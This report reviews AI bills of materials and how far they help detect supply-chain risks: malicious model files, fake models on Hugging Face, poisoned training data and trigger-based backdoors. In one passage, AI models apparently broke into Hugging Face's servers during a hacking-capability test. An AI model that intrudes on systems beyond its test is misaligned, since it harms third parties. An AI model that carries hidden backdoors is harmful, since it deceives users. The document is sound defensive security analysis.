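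The method also works only for models with a public page, so it does not help with models available only through an API.

### Recording the training as it happens

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that trains AI models and generates their bills of materials. The team, from Ghent University and the research centre imec, wanted a neutral third party to observe the training so that customers would not have to trust the developer's account of it.

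A developer sends the platform a model, a dataset and the training settings, but can't run their own code on it. The platform trains the model in a container, a closed-off environment on the server, and records the settings and software it uses. After training, it hashes every input and output file and lists the hashes in a signed attestation made with in-toto, a framework for recording the steps of a supply chain. It then produces and signs an AIBOM in CycloneDX format that references the attestation.

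The hashes tie the record to particular files. If the developer in the earlier example had trained on this platform, the AIBOM would contain the hash of the base model the developer actually used. Anyone with a copy of the free model could compute its hash and see that it did not match. Customers can check the finished model in the same way, in case someone replaced it after training.

This check requires a copy of the file. A customer can't tell what a private dataset contains from its hash. The hash becomes useful only if an auditor, or the developer in a later dispute, produces the dataset and others can confirm it is the same one.

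Vandendriessche and colleagues measured how much time and storage an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) requires, using a single computer with a consumer graphics card. They ran training jobs of 5 to 100 epochs (passes through the data), which took between 13 and 231 seconds on average. Producing the AIBOM took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds however long the training lasted, or about 3 percent of the shortest job's time and less than 0.2 percent of the longest's. The AIBOM was also small compared with the models and datasets.

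These were very small jobs, and larger files take longer to hash, but the overhead should stay low. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a terabyte would take about 17 minutes, which is very little compared with a training run that lasts weeks. Datasets that change constantly are harder to handle because each change produces a new hash.

The team assessed the platform's security by considering possible attacks and the defences against each. Changing a file after training would be easy to detect, since its hash would no longer match. Poisoned data would get through, because the platform checks whether a dataset's structure is valid but not whether its contents are harmful. The AIBOM would then accurately record training on bad data. Anyone who later identified the poisoned file could still search AIBOMs for its hash and find the models trained on it.

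Trust in the records also depends on the platform being honest and secure. The platform signs all its records with a single key, so anyone who stole the key could sign false ones. An intruder who broke out of a container might interfere with the training while the platform kept producing valid signatures. Some other projects use special processor hardware that shields the training from the rest of the machine and can prove which code ran. The Ghent team decided against such hardware for now because it adds cost, ties the system to certain processors and has had its own security flaws, but they suggest adding it later.

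The main obstacle to wider use is that developers can't run their own code on the platform. This ban is necessary because a developer who could run any program there might falsify the record. But it limits the current version to certain tasks on tables and images using Google's TensorFlow software, which rules out training large language models. The team calls the platform a proof of concept, unsuitable for production use. Each record also covers only one training run, and the team leaves linking the records of successive models into a full ancestry for future work.

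Large AI companies train with their own code and guard their data closely, so few would probably hand both to an outside platform. They could run a similar system themselves, and its hashes would still reveal later changes to the files. But customers would again have to trust the developer's account of the training, because the developer would control the system and the signing key. The team suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform, which would keep the observer independent if companies agreed to use it.

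## How complete AI bills of materials are, and which risks they reveal

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected the records of 2.94 million public models on Hugging Face, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and used the OWASP generator to produce an AIBOM for each. Their results show how much a buyer can extract from public pages but don't cover what suppliers put in their own AIBOMs.

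### What the records contain

The generator sorts the fields into five categories. In each one, it multiplies the share of fields it could fill by the category's weight. It then reduces the total if several important fields are empty.

| Category | Maximum points | Average share filled | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields, such as the format and serial number | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
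| Metadata, such as the supplier and main purpose | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts, such as the name, version and licence | 20 | 82% | 16.4 |
| Model card, such as datasets and limits | 30 | 20% | 5.9 |
| Links, such as the source code and research paper | 10 | 68% | 6.8 |

The points add up to about 57, and deductions bring the average score down to 54.3 out of 100. Even that score overstates how well the models are documented, because the generator writes the required fields itself and can always fill in a model's name and version. The worst-documented model still scored 46.6, less than 8 points below the average.

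The gaps are largest in the fields specific to AI. About 73 percent of the AIBOMs include a licence, but only 39 percent name a dataset, 17 percent mention technical limits and 10 percent cover safety risks. Nearly all have a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contain more than placeholder text. Energy consumption, which Helen Oakley listed as part of an AIBOM, appears in 19 AIBOMs.

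Some fields are empty in every AIBOM, including intended use, ethical considerations and test metrics. These gaps probably reflect the generator more than the developers, because model cards often describe intended uses and test results, and it is unlikely that none of the 97,940 did. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limitations may affect which fields appear. The study is therefore better evidence of the tool's output than of what developers disclose.

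The fields it counts also leave out a model's ancestors and file hashes, so a model could get a high score with neither listed. A company needs both to trace a faulty base model.

A completeness score also cannot show whether an entry is true. The highest score, 68.7, went to 269 models, many of them compressed or republished copies of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen. An attacker who copied a popular model's page would get about the same score as the original. Buyers need other evidence to catch such a fake, and different kinds of failure require different evidence.

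### Known flaws in libraries

An AIBOM is most useful for finding known flaws in ordinary libraries, because SBOMs are already used for this and AI models need such libraries to run.

Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, tested this in a system for secure research environments, where scientists analyse sensitive data such as health records. Their software listed 6,520 components in 17 data science projects and matched them to 181 known vulnerabilities. In a separate comparison with two existing scanners, 96.2 percent of its matches were correct, and it found 91.4 percent of the vulnerabilities it should have. If those rates apply to the 181 matches, about 7 were wrong and the software missed about 16 other vulnerabilities.

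Most misses came from undeclared libraries and unclear version numbers, which had also hampered the search for Log4j. The real number of misses may be higher, since the figures would probably not include a flaw that all the scanners overlooked. The system still cut the analysts' time for each check from 110 minutes to 41.

Flaws in the models themselves are harder to look up. In 2024, the US Army asked companies how it could automate AIBOMs for its own AI systems. Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* points out that the field lacks a good database of AI weaknesses, and that the proposed ones don't clearly define what an AI vulnerability is. Without such a database, even a company with a complete list of its models has nothing to check the list against.

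### Files that run malicious code

Some model file formats, including the common Python format pickle, can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Others, such as safetensors, are designed to hold only data. If an AIBOM lists a model's files, a company can refuse the risky formats. Hashes can reveal later changes to a file, but not whether it was malicious from the start, so the company also needs to scan the file or open it in an isolated environment before using it.

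In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory tried the format and hash checks on a compressed copy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Their system, AIRS (AI Risk Scanning), blocked a file in an unsafe format and rejected another in which they had changed a single byte. The test used only two planted files, so it shows that the checks work but not how many real attacks they would stop.

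Safer formats don't remove the problem. In November 2026, a researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which users had downloaded 2,428 times (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). Two of them had a Windows program hidden in a part of the model file that loading software ignores. An AIBOM would have listed these as normal model files with valid hashes. Five in 3.27 million is a tiny share, but the scan would have missed any attack it couldn't recognise.

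Datasets can be dangerous in the same way, as a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the site's dataset-processing software and run code on the company's servers. The intruder then stole credentials, moved through several internal systems over a weekend and gained access to a limited number of internal datasets. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that its own AI models had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities.

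An AIBOM would probably not have prevented this attack. The dataset was not a component of any product, and a list of Hugging Face's software would not have shown weaknesses that nobody had reported yet. Hugging Face stopped the attack by detecting unusual activity and then fixed the weaknesses.

The company found no evidence that the intruder had changed public models or datasets. If the intruder had altered a popular model, customers who had recorded its hash before the attack could have noticed the change, but those who first recorded it afterwards would have recorded the altered model's hash.

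### Models published under a false name

In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer reported a fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face that contained a trojan, a malicious program disguised as a harmless one. Sina's *HuggingFace现山寨OpenAI模型项目，内含恶意木马* (2026) gives the fake's address as "Open-OSS/privacy-filter". "Open-OSS" is the account that published it, while OpenAI's own account is "openai".

An AIBOM generated from the fake model's page would have repeated the page's false description, but its package URL would have contained the name of the account that actually hosted the model. A company that searched only for "privacy-filter" would have missed the fake, but one that allows models only from approved accounts could have rejected it automatically, much as an SBOM can expose a package with a misspelled name.

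A digital signature is stronger evidence than an account name as long as the buyer knows whose signature to expect, because someone who makes a fake can validly sign it with their own key. Neither check will help if an attacker takes over the real publisher's account and signing key.

Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported in October that researchers had found large numbers of such fakes on Hugging Face. Users who wanted to run Qwen2, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, ended up mining cryptocurrency for someone else. One of the most popular fakes contained no AI model at all. Trying it out might have exposed that one, but a fake that also includes a working copy of the real model would pass such a test.

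### Poisoned data and hidden backdoors

AIBOMs reveal least about harmful training. Poisoned data can give a model a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. For example, an insurance model might approve any claim that contains a certain phrase. Its AIBOM could be complete and accurate yet contain no sign of the backdoor.

In the completeness study, 61 percent of the AIBOMs list no dataset, so a search for Hugging Face models trained on a dataset known to be poisoned would miss many of them.

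*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Trusted AI Bill of Materials" that gives every dataset a signed hash and links the dataset to the weights trained on it. The paper lists detecting poisoning among the scheme's uses, but a signed hash can expose only changes made after signing, so data poisoned earlier would pass.

For very large datasets, the team suggests signing the hashes of only a sample of the data. This would save time but make small changes easy to miss. If an attacker alters ten blocks and the hashes cover a random 1 percent of the dataset's blocks, the hashes have only about a 10 percent chance of covering any altered block.

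Testing the finished model can reveal more, but the methods are still weak. Language models tend to assign higher probability to text from their training data than to new text. Nathanson and colleagues used this to check whether a model had trained on certain material. In a trial with 30 items, a test set to wrongly flag 5 percent of clean items caught half of the contaminated ones. The corresponding figure in the control run was 27 percent, so much of the apparent success may be noise. The team recommends using such tests only to decide what to investigate further.

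This method also requires the tester to have the suspicious text. Finding a backdoor is even harder if the trigger could be any phrase, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

### The objection that a list is static

Trail of Bits mainly objects that a static list can't capture everything about how a model is trained and used. For example, an attacker who controls the order in which a model sees its training data may be able to change what it learns. The dataset would be the same, so its AIBOM entry would still be correct. Trail of Bits adds that customers who use a model through an API may have no way to detect poisoned web data or backdoors.

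The company still called AIBOMs a natural extension of existing bills of materials, and recommended combining them with data cleaning, searches for anomalies and checks of the training environment. The Institute for Security and Technology's memo, which argues for AIBOMs, acknowledges the same limit.

Radanliev and colleagues make the record less static with a tool that records the system before, during and after each run, including libraries that load only while the program is running. They tested the records by using them to rebuild the software at four sites. The rebuilt versions were a 98.7 percent match to the originals, and the containers were identical at three of the sites.

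They also propose recording the random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the random choices in training. This comes closest to addressing the example about the order of the data. In principle, someone could repeat the training with the same seeds and check whether the result matched. For a large language model, that would mean paying for the training twice, and some hardware gives slightly different results each time even with the same seeds.

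The tests show that a detailed record can help people rebuild software and find known flaws. They ran under controlled, partly simulated conditions, and the main example was a conventional model that predicts cancer outcomes, not a language model. The team reports no test with poisoned data or backdoors, and only argues that dataset records would help investigators after an attack.

Nathanson and colleagues came to agree with much of the objection. They first designed a detailed AIBOM and tried it on their laboratory's internal AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Answering many of its questions required information that the publisher had not released or that nobody could verify. The team also concluded that a list of components does not show how they interact to create a vulnerability. They therefore developed AIRS, which tests a model automatically and attaches the results to the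 model's record.

This is a better answer for buyers who have the model's files, because they can repeat the tests instead of trusting the publisher. But AIRS examines only the model, not the tools, documents or other programs it works with, so it would miss the malicious skills and altered memory files that Hughes warns about.

TAIBOM links signed records of the data, code and weights. If someone found a flaw in training code, a company could follow the links to every model trained with it. Safronov and colleagues have published software for this, but their paper reports no trial and compares TAIBOM with other formats only by argument. They also treat SPDX unfairly by saying it can't distinguish training data from test data, when SPDX 3.0 has separate labels for the two.

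They write that "trusted" does not mean secure, because the system depends on honest data providers and a safe signing process. They also acknowledge that they have no method yet for withdrawing signatures when a dataset turns out to be poisoned. Without one, customers could go on accepting models trained on that data because every signature would still be valid.

### Who will demand AIBOMs

Suppliers have little reason to do this work unless customers or governments ask for it. Hughes and Turner expected the US government's buying power to spread SBOMs. That pressure has weakened since the White House withdrew its common rule for agencies in January 2026, because a supplier may now face different demands from each agency, or none.

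The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that it doesn't require an AIBOM. If a supplier puts the information in a long text document, customers' software can't search that document the way it searches an AIBOM.

In the institute's memo, Friedman and Leiserson argue that governments need to work on the supply of AIBOMs and the demand for them together. On the supply side, companies, researchers and public agencies would agree on the minimum contents of an AIBOM, so that developers could build tools for it. These talks could drag on without result because no customer is waiting for one. On the demand side, laws and contracts would require AIBOMs. If these came before an agreement, every customer might want something different, and suppliers would probably fight the requirement.

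They propose that an independent nonprofit bring the parties together in two working groups, one for the contents and one for contracts and deadlines. Their draft law would give officials 540 days to settle the minimum contents and another 180 days to require AIBOMs in government contracts, which would give suppliers about two years to prepare.

The memo's interim proposal that suppliers keep component records internally has precedents. The payment card industry's security standard requires an inventory of software components, and Congress has required government contractors to certify that they don't use hardware components from three Chinese companies. A supplier that lied about its records could face legal action for breach of contract or false claims.

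Friedman and Leiserson see it as an advantage that a customer can easily check whether a bill of materials exists and has the right format. But such a check would prove little, because all 97,940 AIBOMs in the Hugging Face study had every required field, including those with almost no useful information about the model. If a contract required only a valid AIBOM, a supplier with a model on Hugging Face could generate one with a free tool, without writing any new documentation. A useful contract would have to specify the entries that matter, such as the model's ancestors and file hashes, and give the customer a way to verify them.
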